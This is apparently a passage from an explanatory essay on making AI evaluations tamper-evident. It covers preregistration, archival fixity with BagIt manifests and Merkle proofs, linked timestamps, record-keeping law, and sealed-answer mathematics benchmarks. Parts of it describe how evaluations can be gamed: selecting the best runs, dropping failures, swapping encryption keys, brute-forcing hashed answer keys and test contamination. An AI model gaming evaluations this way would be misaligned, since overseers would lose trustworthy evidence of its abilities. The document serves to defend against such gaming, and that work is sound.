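The evidence that peer review at stage 1 makes hypotheses clearer is disappointing. O'Mahony could clearly identify an average of 69 percent of the hypotheses in Registered Reports and 68 percent in standard papers. HARKing in standard papers might be hiding a real improvement, because a hypothesis is easier to state clearly when its author already knows the result. But other researchers have also found hypotheses in Registered Reports that were too unclear to tell how they had been tested. AI evaluators who adopt the format would have to ask reviewers specifically whether each criterion can be read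 in only one way.

### A retracted paper about rigor

A 2023 paper that recommended preregistration had problems with its own preregistration. "High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable", by Protzko and colleagues, appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* on November 9. It examined 16 findings from studies that used preregistration, large samples and open methods. Replicability is how often repeating an experiment gives the same result. According to *Scientific rigor proponents retract paper on benefits of scientific rigor*, a news report in *Science*, the paper put the findings' replicability at 86 percent, compared with 30 to 70 percent in some other analyses. Its authors included Brian Nosek, head of the Center for Open Science and a leading advocate of preregistration.

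Bak-Coleman and Devezer, in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, objected that the project had not set out to measure replicability. Its original plan was to study a "decline effect", the idea that a finding might weaken merely because scientists keep investigating it, so the published paper involved a kind of outcome switching. Bak-Coleman and Devezer also found that the team had not preregistered the replicability analyses, although the paper said it had.

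Bak-Coleman reported that the authors still could not say whether the analyses matched a preregistration a week after he and Devezer had written to them. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman quoted this in *of course its preregistered just give me a sec* (2023), a blog post from the month the paper appeared. She suggested that the reputation of authors like Nosek might have made reviewers feel less need to look for the plan.

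The journal posted a warning on the paper in December 2023 and retracted it in September 2024, after an investigation of more than seven months. In its notice, the journal cited a "lack of preregistration for measures and analyses supporting the titular claim" and said that the authors chose outcome measures and analyses when they already knew the data, and reported both incompletely.

Hullman publicly criticized the paper before serving as a reviewer late in the investigation. The paper claimed that the project's pilot studies were also preregistered, but Hullman (2024), in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, describes searching for those preregistrations and finding only a handful. Two earlier peer reviewers had complained about the lack of detail on the pilots, so the authors and the journal already knew about the problem.

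The authors replied that they were "embarrassed by our elementary errors" (Hill, 2024, *Science paper about importance of scientific rigor retracted*). Some of them posted their own history of the paper on OSF, and the journal invited them to revise and resubmit, according to UNSW Business School's *Retracted by Nature Human Behavior* (2024). In a comment under Hullman's post, one of the two critics disputes this account, writing that the editors had only left open the possibility of a new paper. The critic adds that the problem was more than a mistake, because the authors had held back some unfavorable results or moved them to the supplement. Another commenter said the journal had held this paper to a higher standard than most, since many published papers have similar problems, but that this might be fair because "you have to start somewhere".

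Readers need only the dated plan to check the claim about preregistration. They can see whether it names the measure in the title without knowing whether the authors were careless or dishonest. The paper was an ordinary article, so its reviewers could assess it without making that comparison. If it had been a Registered Report, they would have approved the measure at stage 1 and had the plan to compare with the paper at stage 2.

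### The NeurIPS workshops

Machine learning researchers can select their results much as psychologists can. Bell and Kampman give the example of a team that tries many ideas on a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) and publishes only the most promising. They recommend Registered Reports partly because training a model can be very expensive. If reviewers find a flaw in the plan at stage 1, the team can fix it before paying for training.

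NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, hosted preregistration workshops in 2020 and 2021. Such workshops accepted only preregistered work, so authors had to state their hypotheses and experimental plans before running any experiments. But Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams describe both as small, with few submissions compared with the main conference. When they wrote in 2025, machine learning venues still did not require preregistration.

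Part of the difficulty is probably practical. Two rounds of review with experiments in between do not fit easily into a conference's yearly schedule, and reviewers already have more papers to read every year. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams count about 819,000 publications in information and computer science in 2024, up from 476,000 in 2019. They argue that preregistration should be mandatory, but acknowledge that venues and reviewers would have to agree. Advocates are still making the case in psychology too. Syed and Frankenhuis (2025) recommend the format in *Improving research on developmental psychopathology with Registered Reports*, a field where they think decisions based on results have distorted the literature.

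### A plan in two parts for predictive models

Hofman, Hullman and colleagues propose a method for predictive models, which forecast an outcome from data. It is lighter than a Registered Report and needs no journal. Researchers who build such models usually divide their data into three parts. They fit several candidate models to a training set, compare them on a validation set, and measure the winner's accuracy on a test set. They are supposed to use the test set only once. If they adjust the model after seeing a poor score and test it again, the new score will tend to be too high, because they have partly fitted the model to the test set.

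Reserving a test set does not stop researchers from choosing a question that makes their model look good. Hofman and colleagues describe an earlier study that predicted how often people would repost a message on social media. The model was right almost 100 percent of the time about whether a message would get at least ten reposts, but on the same data it explained only about 35 percent of the variation in the number of reposts. The first task was easy because very few messages reach ten reposts. If only one message in a hundred did, a program that always answered "no" would be 99 percent accurate. A team that tried both tasks could publish only the first result without misusing the test set.

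The proposed preregistration therefore has two parts. Researchers complete the first before they train anything. It records the question, the outcome and how they will measure it, the data the model may use and how they will divide and filter it, the measure of success, and the simpler methods they will compare the model with. This record would have revealed a late switch from counting reposts to the ten-repost question. Researchers complete the second part after choosing a final model but before running it on the test set, which makes it harder to go back and adjust the model after a bad score.

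Hofman and colleagues asked machine learning researchers to use the template in a practice exercise and interviewed them about it. Several might have overestimated their model's accuracy if they had not followed the protocol. This is encouraging, but an observed exercise cannot show what researchers would do with a publication at stake. The template also cannot prove that nobody looked at the test answers early. Some public competitions offer better protection than a promise not to look, because the organizers keep the answers secret.

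### Room for exploration

Some researchers object that preregistration hinders discovery. Machine learning often progresses by trial and error, and a team cannot say in advance which settings will make a model work. Bell and Kampman note that even psychologists disagree about whether preregistration suits computational research and the development of new methods.

They answer that a plan can specify the search instead of its result. A team can register the range of settings it will try and the rule for choosing among them, or explore freely first and then register a separate test of what it found. Hofman and colleagues' template also allows some exploration. Before completing its first part, researchers may check the data for missing values or errors, but not for relationships with the outcome they want to predict.

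This answers the objection that preregistration forbids exploration, but preregistration still has drawbacks. Researchers in a survey cited by Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams said it could make projects longer and more stressful, though overall they recommended it. Researchers may also register too early, before anyone understands a subject well enough to make a precise prediction. O'Mahony suggests that psychologists may need to do more openly exploratory work before they turn to formal tests.

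A preregistered analysis may also be only one of several reasonable choices, and the others might give different results. Bell and Kampman recommend a multiverse analysis, in which researchers run every reasonable version and report all the results. For an AI evaluation, researchers could score the same outputs under strict and lenient marking and publish both scores, but use only the registered rule to decide whether the model passes.

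The evaluators of the drug-interaction model in the earlier example could register the pass mark and the use of the average, and then study the wrong answers freely. If they noticed that the model often missed interactions with herbal remedies, they could report this as an exploratory finding. To test it properly, they would need to register a new evaluation with new questions, because the old ones had suggested the idea.

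## Archives: fixed records and revisable descriptions

The evaluators of the drug-interaction model can study its wrong answers only if all 1,000 transcripts survive unaltered. Each transcript records one question, the model's answer, the settings and any errors. Registries and Registered Reports do little to protect transcripts, because they fix the plan and leave the data with the researchers. Archivists' long-standing rule for protecting data is to keep each record as they received it and put everything they learn about it in a separate description, which they can revise.

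Suppose an archive has cataloged an unsigned letter as written in about 1790. A historian recognizes the handwriting and shows that the writer was born in 1801. The archivist corrects the catalog and notes who made the change, when and why, but does not alter the letter. If the letter itself contains a mistake, the archivist notes it in the catalog rather than correcting the letter. In an AI evaluation, the observations correspond to the letter and the interpretations to the catalog entry.

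### How archives keep records intact

Archivists also protect provenance, the history of where an item came from and who changed it, when and why. They keep the papers of one person or office together instead of sorting them by subject, and they preserve the order that person or office used, because it can be evidence. In the example, the evaluators might blame the second run's low score of 79 percent on a slow server. That explanation is plausible if most of the run's 42 wrong answers came within a few minutes of each other, but the evaluators couldn't check this if someone had sorted the transcripts into right and wrong answers and discarded their order and times.

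The Open Archival Information System (OAIS), an international standard, distinguishes between what an archive receives, what it stores and what it gives to readers. Evaluators might submit the transcripts and the plan. The archive would store them with their digests, their provenance and enough documentation for an outsider to understand them, such as a list of error codes to explain "error 14" in a transcript. Readers might receive a copy with patients' names removed. The stored version doesn't change when the archive releases an edited copy, so a regulator can still compare the two.

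Stored files can change even if nobody edits them, because disks fail and copying sometimes goes wrong. Archivists use the term fixity to mean that a file has not changed. They check it by recomputing the file's digest and comparing it with the stored one, and they log each check. PREMIS, a standard that the Library of Congress maintains, specifies that a log entry should give the event's type, date and outcome, and identify the file and the person or program responsible. A log might show that a program checked all 1,000 transcripts on March 3, found that number 412 no longer matched, and replaced it from a backup the next day.

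A backup protects against more than accidents only if it is independent. LOCKSS ("Lots of Copies Keep Stuff Safe"), a system from Stanford, lets many libraries hold their own copies of the same journals. The libraries' computers regularly compare copies by hashing them together with a new random string, so each library has to hash the file it holds now and cannot reuse an old digest. If one copy differs from most of the others, the library repairs it using those copies. A company that keeps three copies of its transcripts on its own servers is safe from a broken disk, but it can still edit all three. If a university and a customer each hold a copy, the company would need their help to edit every copy.

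### A bag of 1,000 transcripts

A sealed evidence bundle is a complete set of observations with a list of digests that exposes any later removal or edit. Evaluators can build one with BagIt, a format that the Library of Congress and many universities use to store and transfer files. Kunze, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *The BagIt File Packaging Format (V1.0)*, define a bag as an ordinary folder that contains the files to be preserved, called the payload, and some small text files about them. A bag for the drug-interaction evaluation could look like this:

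```
drug-evaluation/
    bagit.txt                  version of the format
    bag-info.txt               who made the bag, when, and what is in it
    manifest-sha512.txt        digest of every transcript
    tagmanifest-sha512.txt     digests of the three files above
    data/
        run-1/question-001.json
        ...
        run-5/question-200.json
```

The manifest has 1,000 lines, each with a digest and the name of a file. The tag manifest lists the other text files in the same way, including the manifest, so the tag manifest's digest depends on everything in the bag. To seal the bag, the evaluators send this digest to a time-stamping authority. They store the stamp next to the bag because the stamp cannot be among the files it covers.

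| What the company does | How a reader can tell |
|---|---|
| Edits a transcript | Its digest differs from the one in the manifest |
| Deletes a transcript | The manifest lists a file that is missing |
| Adds a transcript | The manifest does not list it |
| Deletes a transcript and its line in the manifest | The manifest's digest differs from the one in the tag manifest |
| Deletes a transcript and rewrites both manifests | The tag manifest's digest differs from the stamped one |
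| Leaves out a transcript before sealing | The reader cannot tell from the digests |

Without the stamp, the fifth trick would work. Kunze and colleagues warn that manifests protect against accidental corruption but not deliberate attacks, because anyone who can edit a file can usually edit the manifest too. They suggest adding measures such as digital signatures. A signature proves who sealed the bag, but the company could sign a new version later, so the evaluators also need the independent stamp.

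The metadata in bag-info.txt is optional, but two fields help reveal missing data. One gives the total size of the payload and the number of files, so even before computing any digests, a reader can notice that there are only 999 transcripts. Another gives the bag's place in a group. If the evaluators made a separate bag for each run and labeled them "1 of 5" to "5 of 5", a missing bag would be obvious.

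The scores should go in a separate, dated file that cites the bag's digest. If the evaluators later rescore the answers, they can add a second file without changing the sealed bag.

Digest checks can also fail after a harmless alteration. Kunze and colleagues give the example of the surname Nuñez, which computers can encode in different ways that look identical on screen. One of Apple's file systems converts file names to a single encoding, so a checking program may report that a file is missing when it is visible in the folder. Some checking tools on Windows convert line endings and so compute a different digest for the same text. Evaluators can avoid most of these false alarms by using plain file names and hashing the exact bytes of each file. Otherwise, readers may get used to ignoring failed checks.

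### Proving that one transcript belongs to the set

Suppose a hospital wants to see how the model answered one question. The company could send the transcript with the whole manifest, but the proof can be shorter if the evaluators also arrange the digests in a Merkle tree, the structure that certificate logs use.

With four transcripts, the evaluators first compute the digests A, B, C and D. They then hash these in pairs:

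E = H(A || B)

F = H(C || D)

top = H(E || F)

The evaluators write the top digest in bag-info.txt before they seal the bag. To prove that the third transcript belongs to the set, the company sends the hospital that transcript together with D and E. The hospital hashes the transcript to get C, hashes C with D to get F, and hashes E with F. If the result equals the top digest in the sealed bag, the transcript was in the set when the evaluators sealed it. To pass off a different transcript, the company would have to find other inputs that produce the same top digest, which is infeasible with a secure hash function.

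The proof for four transcripts needs two digests. Each time the number of transcripts doubles, the tree gains one level and the proof gains one digest. Since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, ten digests are enough for 1,000 transcripts. With SHA-256 they take up 320 bytes, compared with 32,000 for the full list.

The hospital also learns the digests of some other transcripts, or of groups of them, so the evaluators should add a nonce to each transcript to keep short answers hidden. The proof doesn't show whether the transcript is typical. A company could use such proofs to show customers ten excellent answers from a set of a thousand mostly bad ones, so some testing protocols have a verifier choose at random which part of a bundle the company must open.

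### MathLedger's evidence pack

*MathLedger* (Abdullah, 2026) describes a prototype learning system that packages its experiments in a similar way. The system's updates depend on whether a verifier program accepts a piece of mathematical reasoning. Each experiment's evidence pack contains the settings and timing of the run, a verdict on how strong a claim the run supports, and a manifest of SHA-256 digests. One of these digests is for a file that the operators freeze before the run, which contains rules such as limits on how much the results may vary. If they loosened a limit afterwards, the file's digest would no longer match the one in the manifest.

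The system also keeps its failures. Each item has a label showing whether the verifier accepted it, rejected it or could not decide, or whether a rule blocked the update. The checking program rejects the whole pack if a label is missing or invalid. An AI evaluation could use similar labels for runs that crashed or timed out. Evaluators might otherwise delete these runs as worthless, and a company might be tempted to create one by stopping a run that was going badly.

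Abdullah writes that the pack verifies only that the files are intact, that the run can be repeated with the same result, and that the stated rules were attached to it. It does not verify correctness, safety, alignment or legal compliance, and the rules in the current version are placeholders. The design assumes an operator who is honest but makes mistakes. It does not protect against someone who builds a biased verifier, writes bad rules or manipulates the computer during the run.

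The experiments are also a modest test of the idea. They used synthetic data and a stand-in for the real proof checker, and part of the system itself carried out the audit that verified all 100 blocks of one version's ledger. The paper openly reports that every run failed the limit on variation.

A reader can rerun MathLedger's demonstration with the same random seed and compare the new digests with the published ones. Evaluators of a commercial language model usually cannot offer this check, because the model may answer the same question differently each time. The stored transcripts may then be the only evidence of what the model did.

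### Linked timestamps and their renewal

An evidence bundle may have to outlast the company that stamped it. In 1991 Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, two researchers at the American laboratory Bellcore, proposed a way to date digital documents without having to trust the service that issues the dates. The service links each stamp to the one before it. In simplified form, the nth link is

Lₙ = H(Lₙ₋₁ || dₙ || tₙ)

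where dₙ is the digest of the customer's document and tₙ is the time. Suppose a company bribes the service to insert a plan between stamps 500 and 501. Stamp 501 depends on stamp 500, so the service would have to recompute stamp 501 and every later one, and other customers already hold those. The original scheme also included each customer's identity, so that someone who doubted a stamp could ask the neighboring customers for theirs.

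The service could still invent an entire false chain and show it to a newcomer. To prevent this, it can regularly publish the latest link somewhere nobody can alter. Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) describes how the company Surety has used the idea since 1995 and printed its digests in *The New York Times*. To change an old stamp, a forger would have to replace copies of the newspaper in libraries around the world.

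Haber and Stornetta write in *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management* that the security of such a scheme depends on one-way hash functions and the reliable availability of certain digests. Publishing the digests in a newspaper keeps them available, but hash functions, like the signing keys behind ordinary timestamps, do not stay secure forever.

An archive can keep its evidence verifiable by renewing it while the old methods are still secure. Suppose that in 2040 cryptographers begin to find weaknesses in SHA-512. The archive checks the bag against its original manifest, computes a second manifest with a stronger hash function, and gets a new timestamp that covers both manifests and the old timestamp. In 2060 a reader can use the new timestamp to confirm that the old timestamp existed in 2040, when nobody could yet have forged it.

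The second manifest is necessary because a new stamp that covered only the old stamp would still connect the transcripts to their date through the weak hash function. The archive also has to renew the files before anyone can construct a false transcript that matches an old digest, because after that nobody can be sure that the file being renewed is the original.

BagIt lets archives add a stronger manifest without rebuilding the bag. But the tag manifest must list every manifest, so adding one changes it. The archive should keep a copy of the original tag manifest, because the first timestamp applies only to that version.

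### Runs that never went in

A sealed bundle proves only that nothing changed after sealing, and this is its most serious limit. If the company runs the evaluation eight times and seals the five best runs, every digest will match, and the company could still label the bags "1 of 5" to "5 of 5".

Evaluators can reduce this problem by sealing each record as they produce it. Kao chains evidence records much as Haber and Stornetta do, computing each new link from the previous link and the next record. Kao argues that anyone who produced two different sequences with the same final link would have found a collision in the hash function. If the evaluators publish a link after each run, they can't drop the second run after seeing the fifth. They could still conceal runs from before the first link, or keep a second chain in private.

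Outside records help more. If evaluators report five runs of 200 requests each and reach the model through another company's servers, that company's logs should show 1,000 requests. A total of 1,600 would suggest three hidden runs. A developer that tests its own model on its own computers has no such independent check unless an outsider conducts or observes the evaluation.

### Transcripts that someone has to delete

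Archivists' rule of leaving records unchanged can conflict with privacy and safety. For example, a question writer might have copied a real patient's name and medication into question 12, or the model might have answered another question with instructions for making a poison. European data protection law may require the company to erase the patient's details, and nobody should publish the instructions.

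The evaluators can delete the transcript but keep its line in the manifest. The other transcripts still match their digests, and readers can see that a file is missing, although the bag is no longer complete under the BagIt rules. A note should state who deleted the transcript, when and why, as in an archive's event log. If the transcript contained a nonce, deleting every copy of the transcript and the nonce also prevents anyone from checking guesses about the patient's details against the digest.

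Restricting access to hazardous material is often better than deleting it. BagIt lets a sender leave files out of a bag and list web addresses where the recipient can fetch them. Kunze and colleagues included this feature mainly for efficiency, but evaluators could use it to publish a bag while keeping its dangerous transcripts on a server that only approved researchers can reach. The manifest would still contain the transcripts' digests, so the researchers could check that they had received the originals.

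A dishonest company could also delete transcripts to raise its model's average, claiming that they were hazardous. In the example, deleting 25 of the wrong answers would be enough for the model to pass. An independent person should therefore read each transcript before it is deleted and sign a statement of its score, so that the score still counts toward the average.

### Keeping the model

Transcripts show what a model answered, but researchers need the model itself to ask it new questions. Developers regularly withdraw old models, and researchers who had access to a model only through the developer's servers then cannot rerun the evaluation. A digest of the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) can confirm that two copies are identical but cannot be used to recreate a lost one.

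Some developers have promised to keep their models' weights. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. When OpenAI retired GPT-4 from ChatGPT earlier that year, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would keep the weights on a special hard drive for future historians. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, take up two terabytes, so storage is not a major obstacle. Running old models for the public is much more expensive.

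These promises are voluntary and do not give outsiders a right to test the stored models. Anthropic's promise could also lapse if the company failed. To repeat an evaluation exactly, evaluators would need the same instructions, software and tools as well as the weights. If the model searched the web during the test, the pages may have since changed.

The EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI models requires signatories that develop the most advanced models to protect the weights from theft until they publish or securely delete them. It does not require developers to keep the weights.

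### What the law requires developers to keep

The EU has the most detailed rules on test records, though some do not apply yet. The EU AI Act's *Article 18* requires providers of high-risk AI systems to keep their technical documentation for ten years after they put the system on the market. This duty starts on December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The European Commission's *Annex 4* requires the documentation to include test logs and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Full transcripts would be a natural way to provide the logs, but the annex does not explicitly require them to include every answer.

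Article 18 also requires EU countries to set conditions for keeping the documents available if a provider goes bankrupt. The act sets a much shorter minimum for the logs that high-risk systems generate automatically. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, providers must keep these for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly on personal data, provide otherwise.

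General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, come under different rules. Developers who sign the code of practice agree to keep a detailed description of their evaluations of the most serious risks, including the results, for at least ten years after a model's release. This description is an interpretation, and a developer could delete the transcripts and still comply with the measure. Signatories also agree to keep earlier versions of general model documentation for ten years and to protect the information from "unintended alterations". This wording covers accidental changes, such as those caused by a failed disk, better than deliberate ones, such as an employee altering a score to make it look better. Neither measure requires digests or independent timestamps.

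New York came close to a stricter rule. According to the National Law Review, the RAISE Act that the governor signed in December 2025 required developers to record and keep enough information on specific tests and results for third parties to replicate them. But the governor had already negotiated changes with lawmakers. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, effective January 1, 2027.

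The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the original text with one that does not require developers to keep test records. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report when they release a new model, and the larger companies must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. If a developer blacks out part of a published document, it must keep the full text for five years. The act sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but it does not expressly list failing to keep the full text as a violation. An earlier Senate draft would have made developers keep the test information for as long as the model was in use and five years afterwards, whereas the final act allows them to delete the transcripts the day after they publish their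 summaries.

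## First Proof and the Ramanujan Challenge: mathematics tests with sealed answers

People who test AI on mathematics have to protect the answers before the test, because a model that has seen a proof in training or found it online can repeat it without solving the problem. In 2026 two groups of mathematicians tried to prevent this by posing problems from unpublished research and encrypting the answers until a set date. One group, First Proof, has run three rounds and changed its procedure substantially after the first. The other, the Ramanujan Machine group at the Technion in Israel, also published digests of the solutions people sent in.

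### Ten questions and a week to answer them

*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) posed ten questions that had come up in the research of its eleven authors. Each had a proof of roughly five pages or less that its author had never put online. One asks whether every network contains a fairly large set of points that are only lightly connected to one another, in a precise sense. The authors published the questions on February 5, 2026, posted the answers in encrypted form, and promised to release the unencrypted answers on February 13. In the meantime, anyone could try the questions on any AI system, including systems that search the web.

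Because the answers were sealed, anyone who posted a correct proof on February 10 could not have copied it from the authors' file unless the file had leaked.

But the seal covered only that file, and related material existed elsewhere. According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, a proof nearly identical to the ninth answer turned out to exist already. An archived copy of one author's website also contained a proof sketch for the first question, but the models failed to fill its gaps.

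The authors had also tested about 20 candidate questions on Google's and OpenAI's models. They switched off the option to share their chats for training, but Google still kept the chats for three days and OpenAI kept them for 30 days. OpenAI later entered the challenge, so its servers had probably held some of the questions before they became public, though there is no sign that anyone at the company looked at them.

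### Why encryption is not a commitment

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it. A commitment must also be binding, but with some ciphers the sender can later release a different key that turns the same scrambled text into a different message.

The simplest example is a cipher that adds a secret digit to each digit of the message and drops any tens. Suppose the evaluators of the drug-interaction model encrypt their pass mark of 85 with the key 37. Since 8 + 3 = 11 and 5 + 7 = 12, they publish the digits 1 and 2. To decrypt them, a reader subtracts the key digit by digit, adding ten wherever the result would be negative, and gets 85. But if the evaluators would prefer a pass mark of 80, they can say the key was 32, and the same subtraction gives 80. For every number from 00 to 99, there is a key that produces it from the published digits, so publishing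 them doesn't commit the evaluators to any pass mark.

Cryptographers call this cipher the one-time pad, and its key must be as long as the message. Everyday ciphers use short keys, so a sender cannot feasibly invent an arbitrary new message on release day and find a key that produces it. But with AES-GCM, one of the most common methods, a sender can prepare a single encrypted file that opens as one document with one key and as a different document with another. The sender has to write both documents in advance, which is not hard if a question has only two possible answers.

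The fix is to publish a digest of the unencrypted answers, made with a nonce, next to the encrypted file. On release day, readers can decrypt the file and check the answers against that digest. A digest of the encrypted file would not be enough, because it would still match if a different key decrypted the file to different answers.

The risk of someone swapping the sealed answers was small for First Proof. Mathematicians can judge a proof on its merits regardless of when it was written, so the authors could have gained little from a swap except to hide their own mistake. The risk is greater when the answer key is a list of numbers, because changing one number could change every entrant's score.

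### Answer keys that stay sealed

An answer key can also stay secret permanently. Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, proposed publishing questions together with hashes of their answers. A developer could then hash its model's answer and check whether the result matches the published hash. Bricman intended this for subjects such as bioterrorism, where a readable answer key would be dangerous.

Several experts write questions, hash their answers and send the questions and hashes to an auditor. The auditor passes each question to the other experts, who answer it and hash their answers in the same way. The auditor then keeps only the questions that enough experts answered and for which the hashes match. This removes many doubtful questions without the auditor reading any answers. The check is useful because outsiders cannot spot mistakes in an answer key they cannot read.

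The method works only for answers with a single correct spelling, such as the standard name of a chemical. It would not work for First Proof's questions, because two mathematicians almost never write the same proof word for word.

Guessable answers are the main weakness, because the hash cannot include a secret nonce. Developers need to know every input to the hash to check an answer, so Bricman hashes each answer together with its question, which is public. This forces attackers to guess at each question separately, but does not stop them from guessing.

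Bricman's other defense is a deliberately slow hash function, set so that each guess takes about a minute on one processor core. Trying all the names on a list of 10,000 chemicals would take about a week on one core, but less than two hours on 100. A language model could speed this up by ranking the most likely names first. Bricman acknowledges that the protocol can only make such attacks require more computation, and argues that a model that finds the answer in a few tries already has some of the knowledge in question.

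### OpenAI's ten attempts

In the first round of First Proof, entrants ran their own systems. The organizers had no formal grading scheme, and they requested but did not require complete transcripts. In their own tests, the organizers gave each model one try per question. Scientific American reported that the models produced confident proofs for all ten questions, but only those for the ninth and tenth were correct.

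OpenAI did better with an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) gives the time of posting as 12:00 a.m. Pacific time on February 14. The organizers date the release of their answers to February 13, while Scientific American puts it early on the 14th. The two releases were too close together for their dates to prove that OpenAI finished its work before it could read the official answers.

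A digest posted while the official answers were still sealed would show that the company had its proofs before the answers were released, but the company's account does not mention one. The company did get the second question wrong, which is some evidence that it did not copy the official answers.

In a post quoted by The Sociable, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, initially named six solutions that the company thought had a high chance of being correct, including its answer to question 2. By February 20, after reading the organizers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis, OpenAI had concluded that this answer was wrong. The company left the attempted proof online and openly changed its verdict on it.

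Even a perfectly timestamped digest would not show how OpenAI produced its proofs. The company was still training the model during the challenge, so it used several versions. An early version solved questions 9 and 10, and later ones solved question 6 and, two days after that, question 4. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had seemed promising. After hearing from experts, they asked it to expand or clarify parts of some proofs. They also had it exchange drafts with ChatGPT.

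For some questions, OpenAI staff chose the best of "a few attempts". If a model proves a statement correctly one time in five, and its developers can recognize a correct proof, five attempts give them a 67 percent chance of finding at least one. OpenAI did not give the number of attempts for each question. It added an appendix of example prompts meant to simulate its staff's exchanges with the model, which is less useful than a transcript. The company called the process "not as clean as we would like in a properly controlled evaluation".

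*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, cites a 2026 lecture in which the mathematician Terence Tao objected that developers announce AI's successes on mathematics problems but not its failures, and often leave out the number of attempts, the cost and the human guidance. Adamczewski and Bloom call successes reported this way "a numerator without a denominator".

Their own benchmark avoids sealed answers by using 68 problems that nobody had solved. Each model gets a budget of $300 per problem and must write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved 3 percent of the problems, and the other four systems solved none. First Proof kept its sealed answers and dealt with the missing information differently.

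### The organizers run the tests

In the second round, the organizers tested all four systems themselves between May 28 and June 1 (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three were harnesses, meaning software that calls one or more models many times to work on a problem and check the results.

The organizers started a fresh cloud computer for each system, copied the software and the ten problems onto it, and let the system work for up to 24 hours. Nobody could give the system hints once it started. Each system had to log its models' inputs and outputs, including their reasoning. The organizers then collected the results and shut the computer down. They describe the systems' autonomy as "near-guaranteed", compared with "not verified" in February.

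The four systems produced 39 solutions instead of 40 because, as the report discloses, a technical problem left one system without an answer to problem 6. The organizers replaced the systems' names with random animal names such as Ocelot and Badger, and 30 mathematicians refereed the solutions, with at least two experts judging each one. Seven of the ten problems received at least one solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. According to *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026), the best system solved six or seven.

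The organizers also asked the problems' authors to preregister a short description of their own proofs, covering the general strategy, what was new about the argument, and how hard the problem was, judged for example by how long it had taken to solve. This protects against hindsight, because a mathematician may remember a problem as routine after a system solves it overnight, or as deeper than it was after every system has failed to solve it.

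Running the tests gave the organizers more power over the result. For example, they could have run a favorite system twice and published only the better run. But the teams supplied the access keys for the models their software called, so an extra run would probably have appeared in the teams' usage records.

The stricter procedure also excluded some of the most capable systems, because First Proof accepted only publicly available models and software that called them. Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, told Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences that a public service for mathematicians had to test models available to them. Companies could not enter stronger internal models, such as the one OpenAI used in February.

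The third round tested five systems in October. First Proof (2026) reports that the best of them, an academic team's harness called ProofCouncil, solved nine of the ten problems. GPT-6 Astra solved seven on its own, and a harness built on Kimi K3, an open-weight model, solved none. Each problem was solved by at least one system.

| | February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the systems | The entrants | The organizers | The organizers |
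| Systems | Open to anyone | 4 | 5 |
| Time limit | About a week | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Human help | Possible, and nobody verified how much | None during the run | None during the run |
| Grading | Informal discussion online | 30 referees, systems anonymous | 30 referees, systems anonymous |
| Logs | Voluntary | Published | Published |
| Best score | No official score | 6 or 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

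The organizers introduced negative scores for wrong answers, so that a system would score better by leaving a problem blank than by answering it incorrectly. Anthropic's entry, Siege, left some problems blank. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) links to the AI solutions, the referees' reports, the logs and the source code, so readers can examine the grading as well as the final scores.

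A harness can still make several attempts at a problem and submit the best one, as OpenAI's staff did in February, but it has to choose without human help. First Proof also publishes the cost, which the scores alone don't show. The ProofCouncil harness cost $1,888 to run on the ten problems, about 52 times as much as GPT-6 Astra ($36), and solved two more of them.

### A public list of digests

The Ramanujan Challenge let entrants work in private, as First Proof's first round had done, but it kept a better record of what they submitted. Ramanujan Machine Group (2026), in *The Ramanujan Challenge for AI*, posed ten problems about mathematical constants such as π. The group had encrypted proofs of eight of them, and the other two were open conjectures. The first problem asks for a proof that

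−42 + 396 / (−1047 + 38400 / (−4340 + …)) = 6 / (3 − π)

where the dots stand for further fractions that follow a given rule. The terms shown here already give −42.3751, which matches the right-hand side to four decimal places. Entrants could therefore be confident that the formula was true, and had to explain why.

The Ramanujan Challenge ran from July 1 to 23:59 UTC on August 1, 2026. Ramanujan Machine (2026) lists the submissions made through its web page, each with a name, a SHA-256 digest and a time. The group asked participants not to publish complete solutions before August 1, and the digests let participants prove later what they had written when they submitted. The group also promised to credit proofs of the open conjectures in order of submission, so the times could determine who came first. The times come from the group's own website, so an independent timestamp would be stronger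 evidence.

The list contains 163 entries under 34 names. Several entries per person are normal in a contest with ten problems, but one person made 26, which suggests repeated revisions. Two digests appear twice under the same name, so that entrant evidently resubmitted two files unchanged. Twelve entries arrived in the last ten minutes. Another is timestamped 00:01:49 on August 2, less than three minutes after the deadline.

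### Many commitments, one opened

Entrants can abuse a list of digests by committing to several different answers, much as a company can abuse timestamps by stamping several rival plans. Eight of First Proof's ten questions in February were about whether something was true, possible or certain to exist. If a contest had required only yes-or-no answers to those eight, an entrant could have committed to each of the 256 combinations, waited for the official answers and opened the one with a perfect score. The result would have been worthless even though every commitment was binding.

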